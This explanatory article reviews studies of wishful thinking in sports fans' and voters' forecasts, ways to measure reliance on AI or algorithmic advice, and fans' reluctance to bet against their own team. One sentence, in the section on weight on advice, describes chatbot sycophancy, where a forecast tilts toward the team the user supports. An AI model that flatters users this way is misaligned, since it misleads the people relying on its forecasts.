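# AI advice as a corrective for motivated reasoning, and where it becomes overreliance

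## What are desirability bias, deference and overreliance, and how are they measured?

People who want an outcome tend to rate its chances too high, and a forecasting model with no stake in the outcome could in principle correct them. Suppose a sports fan gives her team a 70% chance of winning, then sees that a model gives it 40%. She can stay at 70%, adopt 40%, settle somewhere between, or suspend judgment, which means declining to give a number because she does not know enough. Deference means moving toward the model's forecast because one trusts the model. Whether deference improves her forecast depends partly on the model's quality and partly on whether her 70% came from hope or from private information, meaning relevant facts that she has and the model lacks.

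### Wishes and forecasts

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants to reach shapes how they handle evidence. The classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), distinguishes accuracy goals (wanting to get the answer right) from directional goals (wanting a particular answer). On Kunda's account, directional goals work through ordinary thinking. People search their memory for facts and rules that favour the answer they want, and don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different answer. They also need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, which limits how far they can shift their conclusion. A fan who remembers her team's wins over Saturday's opponent better than its losses may sincerely put its chance of winning at 70%, but she could hardly justify 99% if that opponent led the league. Wanting to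 be accurate as well may not help her much. Kunda suspected that it could even strengthen the bias, since harder thinking produces better justifications, though nobody had tested this properly at the time.

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is the special case of motivated reasoning in which people forecast that an outcome is more likely because they want it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, restricted the term to outcomes that the judge cannot control. A runner who badly wants to win may train harder, which gives her a fair reason for optimism that a spectator lacks. They also warned against assuming that what holds for motivated reasoning in general holds for forecasts. A forecast about a match will be tested by the result, unlike a person's belief that she is sensitive, and the fear of being wrong or disappointed may restrain a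 hopeful forecast or even lower it.

The fan's 70% is therefore not yet evidence of desirability bias, even if it turns out to be too high. A correlation between hopes and expectations isn't evidence of it either. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But a voter who has heard mostly good things about a candidate has a reason both to like him and to expect him to win, and some voters may come to like whoever they think will win. To isolate the effect of the wish, an experimenter has to vary what people want while holding constant what they know.

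In the usual experiment of this sort, participants learn what share of a deck of cards carries a mark, and then whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They predict a marked card more often when it would pay. A later review, *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009), reported that this effect was large and consistent when people had to name an outcome, and essentially absent when they had to state how likely it was. Krizan and Windschitl explain that people who have to guess will guess hopefully. The fan, however, has stated a probability, and for a match rather than a card draw. The review found only seven experiments on events of that kind, which showed a bias overall but had quite mixed results.

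A further difficulty with partisans, meaning people who want one side to win, whether a team or a political party, is that they usually also believe their side is the better one. When a partisan readily accepts welcome news, the news fits both what she wants and what she already believed, so the data alone do not show which of these led her to accept it (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*). Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated the two. Before the 2016 US election, they asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and who they thought would win, then showed them evidence pointing one way or the other. People revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with their earlier expectation. This is better evidence of desirability bias than hopeful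 forecasts alone, and later studies of fans and partisans also need to separate desire from prior belief.

Many forecasting errors occur without any desire for a particular outcome. The best known is neglect of base rates, the frequencies that hold before one learns anything about the particular case. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants then read a description of one member, a man of 30, married, able and well liked. The description had no bearing on his profession, so the probability that he was an engineer was still 70% in one condition and 30% in the other. Participants put it at 50% in both, although they used the base rates correctly when they had no description. They had no reason to want the man to be an engineer, and Tversky and Kahneman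 said that wishful thinking did not explain such errors. A fan may likewise base her 70% on two vivid performances and forget how seldom visiting teams win at that ground, and a neutral spectator who saw the same two matches might also say 70%.

The two sources of error can combine. Kunda describes an experiment in which people judged whether a cab in an accident was green, as a witness claimed. Most people ignore the share of green cabs in the city when they answer this problem. Participants who had to answer as the green-cab company's lawyer took that share into account, and lowered their estimates when green cabs were rare. So a wish may affect whether a person applies a statistical rule she already knows, though the experiment did not rule out that the lawyers simply thought harder. A model's 40% may correct the fan's forecast even if hope had nothing to do with her mistake, so a study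 showing that advice improves forecasts does not necessarily show that it reduces desirability bias.

### Scoring probability forecasts

A forecast that a team has a 70% chance of winning allows for a loss, so one match cannot show that the forecast was wrong. The common measures of forecasting quality all require many forecasts.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated fan gives her team a 70% chance of winning each of twenty matches, the team should win about fourteen. People seldom keep such a tally, which Tversky and Kahneman gave as one reason people don't notice their own errors. In one of their studies, people considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and chose values that the true figure should have had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. The true figure lay beyond them 24% of the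 time. A second group gave odds on values the first group had supplied, and their odds were too cautious. Calibration therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the person.

Bias is a consistent tendency for forecasts to err in one direction, and discrimination is how well they separate likelier outcomes from less likely ones. A forecaster can do well on one and poorly on the other. Massey and colleagues (2011) suggested that experience may improve discrimination in people with a favourite without changing their optimism.

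The Brier score combines these qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with a win coded as 1 and any other result as 0. Lower scores are better. If the fan's team wins on Saturday, her 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the model's 40% scores 0.36. If the team loses, her forecast scores 0.49 and the model's scores 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

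A made-up season of ten matches shows how bias and discrimination affect the score. The fan says 80% before five of the matches, of which her team wins three, and 40% before the other five, of which it wins one. Her forecasts are 20 points too high in both groups, but she can tell which matches her team is more likely to win. The model forecasts 40% every time, so it has no discrimination, and it has no bias over the season because the team wins four of the ten matches.

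| Forecaster | Five matches with three wins | Five matches with one win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 80% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Model | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Fan without her 20-point lean | 60% | 20% | 0.20 |

The fan and the model have equal scores, but her forecasts are biased and the model lacks her knowledge. Removing only her bias would produce forecasts that score better than either. Replacing her forecasts with the model's would also remove the bias, but it would discard what she knows.

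In some sports, researchers can also compare fans' predictions with the point spread, the bookmakers' expected winning margin. If the spread has the visitors winning by 3 points and a home fan expects her team to win by 4, she is 7 points more optimistic than the bookmakers. Researchers treat the spread as a benchmark for unbiased prediction because, over many games, real margins fall on either side of it about equally often. Bookmakers also publish it before the game, so the gap does not depend on who wins. One fan's gap may reflect something she knows, but if the fans of both teams lean 7 points toward their own side, they cannot all be right.

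### Weight on advice

To measure deference itself, psychologists ask a question, give advice, and ask the question again. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the fan moves from 70% to 55% after seeing the model's 40%, her weight on advice is (55 − 70) / (40 − 70) = −15 / −30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its forecast. If she moves away from the advice, to 76%, her weight is −0.2. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close, because a one-point shift is then a large share of the distance between them.

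*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) used this method in three experiments in which 1,500 people estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds. The advice was labelled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. Only the label differed, so a difference in the weight people gave the advice showed how they felt about its source. Giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person is called algorithm appreciation, and giving it less is called algorithm aversion.

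Neither term implies a mistake, and no particular weight does either. In the first two experiments of Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always the true count, so the best weight in hindsight was 1, but participants had no way of knowing that. For the fan, the best weight depends on how reliable the model is, how much information she has that it lacks, and whether its forecast is independent of her hopes. If a chatbot's input indicates which team she supports, its forecast may favor that team, a fault known as sycophancy.

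### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is giving advice more weight than its quality and one's own information justify, and underreliance is giving it less. Much research on AI advice uses a simpler definition suited to tasks with a known answer. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also takes the person's first answer into account. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia. A player who answers Canberra, then switches when an AI suggests Sydney, has overrelied. A player who answers Sydney, then keeps her answer when the AI suggests Canberra, has relied too much on herself. If the player and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether she relied on it.

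In a quiz, the experimenter can count such cases. This doesn't work for Saturday's match, because one result doesn't make a 40% forecast correct or incorrect, and so can't prove that the fan relied on the model too much or too little. Suppose that a week later the model gives her team a 70% chance of winning, she adopts that forecast, and the team doesn't win. Even when 70% forecasts are sound, the team fails to win three times in ten. If she had good grounds to trust the model, following it was no mistake, and she should do the same next time. Likewise, if she sticks to her own forecast of 70% when the model's sound forecast is 40%, and her team wins, she was lucky.

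*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) names two ways of judging whether a person relied on advice appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepted advice that turned out to be correct or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she deferred when the adviser could be expected to do better than she would alone. The paper argues against outcome grading because it makes the same decision right or wrong depending on what happens afterwards.

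The outcome-graded version of "appropriate reliance" can be misleading even in tasks with known answers. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and appropriate reliance by this measure rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as participants received more detail with the advice. It rose because participants followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any group in the experiment.

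Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the alternative on a formal footing. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI, counting only cases where its recommendation differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own recommendation)

Guo and colleagues compare γ with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person whose γ is above the ideal overrelies, and one whose γ is below it underrelies. Because someone can follow the AI at the ideal rate but in the wrong cases, they also separate the payoff lost by following too often or too seldom from the payoff lost by following in the wrong cases. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment with questions from a law-school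 admission test, they found that participants had followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their payoff only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

Their ideal decision-maker has to choose one recommendation or the other, whereas the fan can settle on 55%. The same principle still applies, so one judges the weight she gives advice by what she could have known beforehand, or by her results over many matches. In the invented season, whose frequencies we now treat as lasting, she would have scored 0.24 whether she ignored the model throughout or adopted its 40% every time. A weight of 0.5 throughout would have given her forecasts of 60% and 40% for the two groups of matches and a score of 0.22, the best that any single weight achieves. So a weight of 0 was underreliance and a weight of 1 was overreliance, whatever happened in any one match. She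 could do better still by varying the weight, moving further toward the model when she has only hope as a reason to disagree, and less when she has news that the model doesn't include. Calibrated deference means giving advice the weight that its reliability and one's own information justify in each case.

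## Do fans and partisans overrate their own side's chances?

Fans and voters usually expect their own side to win. In a survey of more than 1,000 soccer fans before a game, 93% predicted a win for their favourite team. In US presidential races between 1950 and 1982, the correlation between people's voting intentions and their predictions of the winner ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. Krizan and Windschitl collected these figures. As with the figures from 1932, we can't tell from them whether wishes cause the predictions, or even whether the predictions were too high, since popular teams and candidates often win. American football allows a better test because the same fans can make predictions every week for months, and the point spread is an unbiased forecast to compare with theirs.

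### A season of football predictions

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, surveyed fans of the National Football League (NFL) in each of the 17 weeks of its 2008 season. Fans predicted the winner and margin of each game. The 728 who completed at least one survey were spread across the league's 32 teams. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The week's best forecaster won a further $50, and a website showed everyone's earnings. Massey and colleagues analysed the 386 fans who completed at least 14 surveys. The excluded fans were similar, except that they followed the league less closely.

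In every week of the season, these fans picked their own team at least 60% of the time and other teams about 50% of the time. Their own teams won exactly half their games. A fan was 18.8 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was her favourite. Part of this gap could arise without bias, since fans may favour good teams or know more about their own. Massey and colleagues controlled for the point spread, the actual result, home advantage, the team's record and its chance of reaching the Super Bowl as implied by ticket prices. They also controlled for how much the fan knew about the team and how much of its last game she had watched. With these controls, the gap fell only to 16.4 points.

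The bias dipped early in the season and then rose again, so fans were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. Their discrimination did improve for games involving their own team. The correlation between their picks and the results of those games rose over the season, though it did not for other games, and they got better at picking the winner by about 0.4 percentage points a week. The fan in the invented ten-match season had the same combination of useful knowledge and constant bias.

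The evidence for improvement is weaker than the evidence for bias, because the improvement disappeared when Massey and colleagues used predicted margins instead of picks, while the bias appeared in both. They propose that experience gives fans information that sharpens their forecasts but also helps them justify hopeful ones. This fits Kunda's account, in which people need reasons for the conclusion they want. If the explanation is right, a longtime fan may have a good deal of information that a model lacks and still need correcting. Massey and colleagues acknowledge that more explicit feedback than a weekly table of earnings might reduce the bias.

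Fans' bias toward their own team was largest in close games. As Massey and colleagues summarise it, a team with a 30% chance became a 50/50 proposition in the eyes of its fans, a 50% chance became 70%, and a 70% chance became 90%. However, the second number in each pair is the share of fans who picked the team, not a probability that any fan stated. If every fan of an evenly matched team put its chance at 51%, all of them would pick it and the share would be 100%, though each fan had overrated the team by only one point. The 19-point effect measures how often fans pick their own team when they otherwise wouldn't, and the error in their underlying probabilities could be much smaller.

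### Do fans believe what they predict?

A fan might pick her team out of loyalty without expecting it to win. Massey and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, because fans also leaned toward other teams in proportion to how much they had said they liked them before the season. Half the sample also rated each week how badly they wanted their team to win its next game. They were more likely to pick it in the weeks when they wanted it more, whereas ordinary loyalty doesn't change from week to week. Still, the sums at stake in any one game were tiny, so fans had little money to lose by picking out of loyalty.

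*Is Optimism Real?* (Simmons and Massey, 2012) tested whether fans still favour their own team when there is more money at stake. In the second week of the 2010 season, 770 fans picked the winner of a single game and were promised a gift certificate worth either $5 or $50 if they were right. The 407 partisans got a game involving their own team, and the 363 neutrals got a game involving neither their favourite nor their least favourite team. Partisans picked their own team 81.0% of the time for $5 and 75.7% of the time for $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had all followed the bookmakers' point spread, 54.5% would have picked their own team.

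The odds of picking the stronger team were about four and a half times as high among its own fans as among neutrals, and about a fifth as high among fans of the weaker team as among neutrals.

Simmons and Massey conceded that $500 or $5,000 might have persuaded loyal fans to pick against their team where $50 did not. So they also looked for people who seemed to mean what they said. They counted a participant as a "true believer" only if she gave her pick a better than even chance, said she would be more surprised if it lost, rated her motivation to be accurate at the top of the scale, and said she genuinely believed the team would win. Only 313 people (41%) met all four criteria. Partisans in this group still favored their own teams, whereas they should have predicted like neutrals if partisan optimism were insincere. Each step from fan of the weaker team to neutral to fan of the stronger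 team multiplied the odds of picking the stronger team by 3.3 among true believers, compared with 4.8 in the whole sample.

These answers are self-reports, and a fan who made an insincere pick out of loyalty might defend it afterwards for the same reason. But raising the reward tenfold, to $50, also made little difference, so insincerity probably explains only a small part of the bias, as Simmons and Massey concluded. Optimism was slightly lower for $50 and among true believers, which suggests to them that a few fans picked a team they did not fully believe in.

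### Is the bias a statistical artefact?

Harris and Hahn (2011), whom Simmons and Massey set out to answer, argued that statistical artefacts explain many findings of optimism, and questioned whether people have a general optimistic bias. Their critique applies to studies in which people compare their own prospects with the average person's. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in 100, and each of the 100 knows whether she will get it. Ninety-five will correctly say that their risk is below average. If they answer on a scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely", the other five cannot pull the group's mean back to the middle, so the group looks optimistic even though nobody in it has made a mistake.

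Football forecasts can show whether fans overrate their teams because every game has a winner and a loser, so the 32 NFL teams must average 8 wins over a 16-game season. For *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters* (2015), Love, Kopeć and Guest asked 1,116 NFL fans in spring 2015 how many games their favourite and least favourite teams would win in the coming season. The forecasts averaged 9.59 wins for teams the fans liked and 6.10 for teams they disliked, after averaging by team so that popular teams did not count for more. Neither group of forecasts can be right overall, since both averages differ from 8.

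Love and colleagues also worked out how fans used a team's previous record and compared this with ten seasons of actual results. Their equations give the following forecasts for two sample records.

| Wins last season | Wins that usually follow | Forecast by people who like the team | Forecast by people who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |

People who liked a team and people who disliked it gave its record almost exactly the same weight, and their forecasts differed by about three and a half wins whatever the record was. This again looks like a constant bias added to some real knowledge. Both groups also overestimated how far good teams stay good and bad teams stay bad. People can make this second error without wanting a team to win or lose, and it makes the forecasts of a 12-win team's fans look more partisan than they are.

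Some of this optimism may not come from wishes either. Before the 2014 season, 32 ESPN reporters each forecast the record of the team they covered, and their forecasts averaged 8.93 wins. The reporters may have grown fond of their teams, but Love and colleagues point out that someone who studies one team closely may also see all its improvements and miss those of its rivals. That explanation doesn't account as well for fans' forecasts for teams they disliked, which were almost two wins below the average. Love and colleagues paid fans a flat 25 cents with no reward for accuracy, so some may have exaggerated in both directions. The study shows that fans as a group do expect too much of their own teams, which settles Harris and Hahn's question at least for football, but it can't establish that their wishes are the cause.

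### Does wanting a win cause the error?

Sceptics rely mainly on experiments that randomly give people a small reason to want one outcome. Lifelong loyalty to a team can't be assigned this way. Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments they could find. In games of chance, attaching a prize to an outcome more than doubled the odds that people would predict it (an odds ratio of 2.26 over 12 samples), but raised their judgments of its likelihood by an average of only 0.01 standard deviations over nine samples. For more realistic events, the effect on likelihood judgments was 0.20 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small, and results varied widely across the five samples. Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence for desirability bias "surprisingly thin".

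Many of the null results came from Bar-Hillel and Budescu, who described the effect as "elusive". In four of their experiments, people judged the chance that a random draw would produce a certain colour, with a cash prize that depended on the result. The prize never raised their estimates significantly, and in two experiments it slightly lowered them. Three more experiments used realistic events. People who imagined holding stock in one of two firms competing for a contract did not rate that firm's chances higher. People who would receive a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular outcome occurred rated that outcome slightly more likely. A similar ticket made no difference when people estimated the chance of a 20-point move in the Dow Jones index. In that experiment, however, the experimenters also offered $20 for accuracy, and participants' comments suggested that this might have suppressed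 the effect.

Massey and colleagues reply that a small prize does not create the kind of wish that a fan has. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some very weak wishes have biased people's forecasts. In two experiments by Price, which Krizan and Windschitl review, people joined an arbitrary Team A or Team B for a game of darts, with no history, money or civic pride involved. After watching everyone throw once, they judged which of two players, one from each team, would throw closer to the bull's-eye. The two teams' judgments differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, with each team favoring its own side.

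Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment suggests a rival explanation, that people think mostly about their own side and neglect the opponent. They put people in teams of two and had them estimate their teammate's chance of beating an opponent in each of 20 trivia categories. Participants were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music, as if they forgot that an easy category is easy for the opponent too. On average, their estimates did not favor their teammate. If football fans made the same mistake, they would overrate their team when it is strong and underrate it when it is weak. But Massey and colleagues found that fans favored their own team across the range of chances, including in games it would probably lose, so this explanation cannot account for the bias.

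Hopeful guessing is a stronger rival explanation. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments whose results supported this explanation, which it calls biased guessing. Simmons and Massey answer that football fans know the teams and aren't simply guessing. But even a knowledgeable fan has little basis for picking a winner when the teams are evenly matched, and Massey and colleagues found the largest bias in those games. They took this as a sign of motivated reasoning, which depends on ambiguity, though biased guessing predicts the same pattern. The predicted margins don't settle the matter, since a fan who guesses that her team will win must also predict a margin in its favor.

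The week-by-week ratings of desire are also ambiguous, because fans gave them after making their predictions, and a fan who expected a win may have come to want it more. The football studies therefore show a large and lasting bias in fans' picks. It is less certain how much a fan's wish distorts the probability she would state if asked, which is what a model's forecast would have to correct.

### Voters

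*Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, by Miller, Wang and colleagues, analysed the probabilities that more than 19,000 people gave for the results in individual states. Partisans gave higher probabilities to the candidate they favoured, and the bias was smaller among people with more education and better numeracy. Because the two sides erred in opposite directions, their errors balanced out and the combined forecasts were highly accurate. The null results for likelihood in games of chance evidently do not carry over to elections, where voters have no known odds to report. Krizan and Windschitl suggest a reason for those null results: people who know that half the cards in a deck are marked can simply report 50%, whatever they hope for.

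These probabilities still do not show whether the preference or the expectation came first. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the same election. Voters' preferences predicted changes in their expectations, but not the reverse, which is evidence against the idea that voters come to prefer whoever seems likely to win. The effect of preferences on expectations was stronger among people who identified more with their party, and it remained after controlling for how popular voters thought the candidates were. Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence of cause than a single poll, though something that changed preferences first and expectations later could produce the same result.

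The 2016 experiment by Tappin and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of wanting a side to win, because people were randomly assigned the evidence they saw. The design relied on an unusual feature of that election, which was that many people expected their preferred candidate to lose. Of the 811 people analysed, 314 wanted Trump to win but expected Clinton to, and 91 wanted Clinton to win but expected Trump to, so a poll could be both welcome and surprising to them. Participants rated their expectation on a 100-point slider before and after reading about polls. Many started out nearly certain, which left little room to move toward evidence they already agreed with. Among the 370 who had more room, the median shift was about 3 points toward welcome evidence and less than 1 point toward unwelcome evidence.

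That effect is small, but it came from one short passage about polls, and a voter meets hundreds of such items during a campaign. Both camps showed the bias when Tappin and colleagues excluded people who had been almost certain from the start, many of them Clinton supporters. Before that exclusion, only Trump's supporters seemed biased; afterward, the difference between the camps was no longer significant. The experiment did not assign participants a candidate, so it can't rule out that Trump's and Clinton's supporters had different reasons to distrust particular polls.

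Not every partisan overrates their own side's chances. In *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, Barnfield and Johns (2025) surveyed 1,697 British adults in March 2023 and asked which of the two main parties they wanted to win the next election and how likely each was to win. They also measured hope, which psychologists define as the tendency to believe one can find ways to reach one's goals, and optimism, a general belief that things will turn out well. Only people high in hope expected their preferred party to do especially well, and general optimism made no such difference. Barnfield and Johns think hopeful voters see an election as a joint effort they take part in. If so, some of what looks like wishful thinking among voters is an exaggerated sense of control, which Krizan and Windschitl distinguish from desirability bias. Hopeful supporters also responded less than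 others to forecasts that favoured their own party, apparently because their expectations were already high.

### The 2024 US election

Before the 2024 presidential election, many pollsters thought the race was close to a coin flip. The Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America* (2024) drew on 6,000 interviews conducted between 30 August and 10 October. The median Democrat gave Kamala Harris a 65% chance of winning, and the median Republican gave her 40%. For Donald Trump, the figures were 46% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans. The two groups were about 25 points apart on each candidate, and each put its own candidate 15 to 20 points above even odds. Confidence was also about 20% higher among people who most preferred their own party to the other than among those who felt equally warm toward both. These gaps are a rough guide to how far a partisan's estimate may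 be from a neutral one, because they also reflect everything else that separates Democrats from Republicans, such as the news they follow.

Voters sounded more certain when a pollster offered them words instead of numbers. In Civiqs' mid-October survey of 1,210 registered voters, *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly* (2024), 56% of Republicans thought Trump would "definitely" win and 42% of Democrats thought the same of Harris. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2020, 39% expected a landslide. The two surveys questioned different people, and "definitely" may mean less than 100% to respondents, but the contrast fits the older finding that the form of the question affects how much bias appears. Trump's win does not show that Republicans were right to be certain of it.

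An election result could show voters that they were overconfident, but they may not remember what they predicted. Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, questioned 243 American voters about a week before and a week after the 2024 election. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being less optimistic than they had been. A Trump voter who forgets how confident he was has no reason to discount his confidence next time. Faulty memory cannot explain why the NFL fans' bias persisted, since they saw their results every week, but most partisans keep no such record.

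Trading data from the same election suggest that partisan bias varies with how often people trade. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied anonymous trades on Kalshi, an exchange where people buy contracts that pay $1 if a given candidate wins. Because they did not know how the traders voted, they used election results in each trader's home area as a proxy. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and earned the lowest returns of any group. Among casual traders generally, those from more Republican areas leaned more toward Republican candidates, with a gap of about 7 percentage points between the parties. The gap was zero among people who made more than 100 trades.

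Heavy traders may have lost their bias through practice, or people who can set their politics aside may trade more heavily. The second explanation is more likely, because four months of practice did not remove the football fans' bias. On PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, Crane and Strumpf could see some traders' party registration. In the 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36% on him, so a substantial minority of each group's shares went against their own party. These figures don't directly measure belief, since a trader who expects her candidate to lose may still refuse to bet against that candidate.

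## Is refusing to bet against one's own side an error?

A bet against one's own team pays out when the team loses, so the winnings soften the disappointment. Psychologists call this emotional hedging, and few fans seem to want it. According to the University of Alberta's *How bookmakers tip sports betting odds in their favour* (2019), Brian Soebbing, who teaches sports finance in Edmonton, asks his students each term whether they would always bet on the local hockey team, the Oilers. Most raise their hands, and only a few Oilers fans say they would usually bet on the other side.

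Overoptimism could explain the refusal. Suppose the fan who gives her team a 70% chance can pay $10 for a bet that returns $20 if the team fails to win. By her own estimate the bet returns $6 on average, so she expects to lose $4. If the model's 40% is right, it returns $12 on average and she should expect to gain $2. Correcting her forecast might therefore change her decision. But if the bet is free, she has no financial reason to refuse it unless she is certain her team will win. Researchers can therefore use free bets to separate fans' beliefs about the outcome from their willingness to bet against their team.

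### Turning down free money

Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, ran six studies with supporters of US presidential candidates and of baseball, football, basketball and hockey teams. Most participants preferred betting on their own side to betting against it. In the fifth and sixth studies, college sports fans were offered a free, real bet that paid $5 if their team lost, and more than 45% turned it down. Morewedge (2015), in *Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket*, reports that 46% of basketball fans who were about to watch the game in person refused the bet, while a small majority accepted.

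*Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarises the researchers' tests of several other explanations. The tests found no evidence that fans feared jinxing the team or suffering reprisals. Fans had no general objection to profiting from other people's misery, since they would gamble on the suffering of rival supporters. Describing the bet as insurance did not make it more acceptable. People readily accepted hedges that had nothing to do with their loyalties.

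Morewedge and colleagues conclude that fans refuse to bet against their own team because accepting the bet would be evidence that they are less loyal than they thought. If fans weigh that unwelcome evidence against the payout, larger payouts should persuade more of them to accept, and they did. Fans were also more willing to accept when the winnings would go to charity.

People are also reluctant to bet against someone they are close to. In *Disloyalty aversion*, Tang, Morewedge and colleagues (2017) found in seven studies that people were less willing to bet on the failure of someone close to them than on their own failure, but as willing to bet on a stranger's failure as on their own. This held when they bet in private, so concern for reputation cannot be the whole explanation.

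Morewedge and colleagues call refusing a free bet against one's own team an anomaly, because it leaves the fan with less money if her team loses and no more if it wins. That makes it an error only if money is all she cares about. People spend money on scarves and season tickets to express the same loyalty, and few would call that irrational. The theoretical paper *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) shows that consistent preferences can include this reluctance. In its example, a fan prefers betting against her team to betting on it when the disloyal bet pays $42, but not when it pays $34.

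Some devoted fans bet against their own team. *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams*, which drew on 190 survey responses and two focus groups, describes fans who do this as a hedge because they expect a defeat to hurt, and others who treat it as just another gamble.

### How the bet feels afterwards

A fan who refuses a hedge because it would feel disloyal is also predicting her own feelings, and she can be wrong. Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Does it Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win?*, tested such predictions during the 2018 football World Cup. They recruited 94 people through the University of Warwick who named England among their three favourite teams, and gave them £3 before each of six England matches. Some participants could keep the money or bet it on England, the opponent or a draw at a bookmaker's real odds. For the rest,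 the experimenters chose at random whether to bet the £3 on England or its opponent. They drew new groups before every match.

Participants with a free choice bet on England 52.6% of the time, bet on its opponent 17.2% of the time, and kept the money 24% of the time. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7 before the match, predicted what it would be in the day after a win or a loss, and rated it again afterwards. England won three of the matches and lost three.

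| Bet | Result | Happiness before | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose England | Win | 5.16 | 6.07 | 5.21 |
| Chose England | Loss | 4.95 | 3.07 | 4.53 |
| Assigned England | Win | 5.35 | 6.22 | 5.57 |
| Assigned England | Loss | 5.11 | 2.95 | 4.84 |
| Assigned opponent | Win | 5.26 | 4.95 | 5.44 |
| Assigned opponent | Loss | 5.66 | 4.89 | 5.39 |

People who had money on England expected the result, good or bad, to affect them far more than it did. The mistake in the fifth row is more relevant to hedging. People whose money was on the opponent expected an England win to leave them slightly less happy than before, but it left them slightly happier. This supports Kossuth and colleagues' conclusion that fans overestimate how bad they would feel about betting against their own side. The test is incomplete because someone else placed these bets, so they were not evidence of people's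 loyalty. People who chose to bet against England were also no less happy after a win, but they may have been less attached to the team to begin with.

Kossuth and colleagues also conclude that fans underestimate how bad it feels to back England and see it lose. The averages in the table suggest the opposite, since those fans expected to drop to about 3 and stayed above 4.5. It is also doubtful that hedging made the loss easier to bear. After a loss, general happiness fell by 0.27 points in both randomly assigned groups. In the regressions, people assigned to the opponent did better than those assigned to England only when the researchers held payouts constant, although the payout is what is supposed to console a hedger. But when asked specifically about the result, people with money on the opponent were less unhappy, at 3.66 against 2.70.

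The study by Kossuth and colleagues gives some reason to think that fans refuse hedges partly because they misjudge how hedging would feel. Participants who expected a win to please them more than a loss would hurt them were more likely to bet on England, which fits that account, but strong loyalty could produce both the expectation and the bet. The sample was also small, as the researchers acknowledge, and a £3 bet may be too little to console anyone.

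### Lopsided bets without a wish

People also bet badly on games where they support neither team. Bettors playing against the point spread predict whether the stronger team will win by more than the bookmakers' expected margin. If New England is favored by 6.5 points over Pittsburgh, a bet on New England pays only if New England wins by at least 7. An accurate spread gives either bet an even chance, yet people pick the stronger team much more often.

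Joseph Simmons, who also worked on the studies of NFL fans, explains this in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. Bettors first judge which team will win, which is easier than judging whether it will beat the spread, and they seldom revise that first impression. They can therefore make this mistake without wanting the team to win. When Simmons, Nelson, Galak and Frederick changed the spreads so that bets on stronger teams were more likely to lose, people still preferred those teams.

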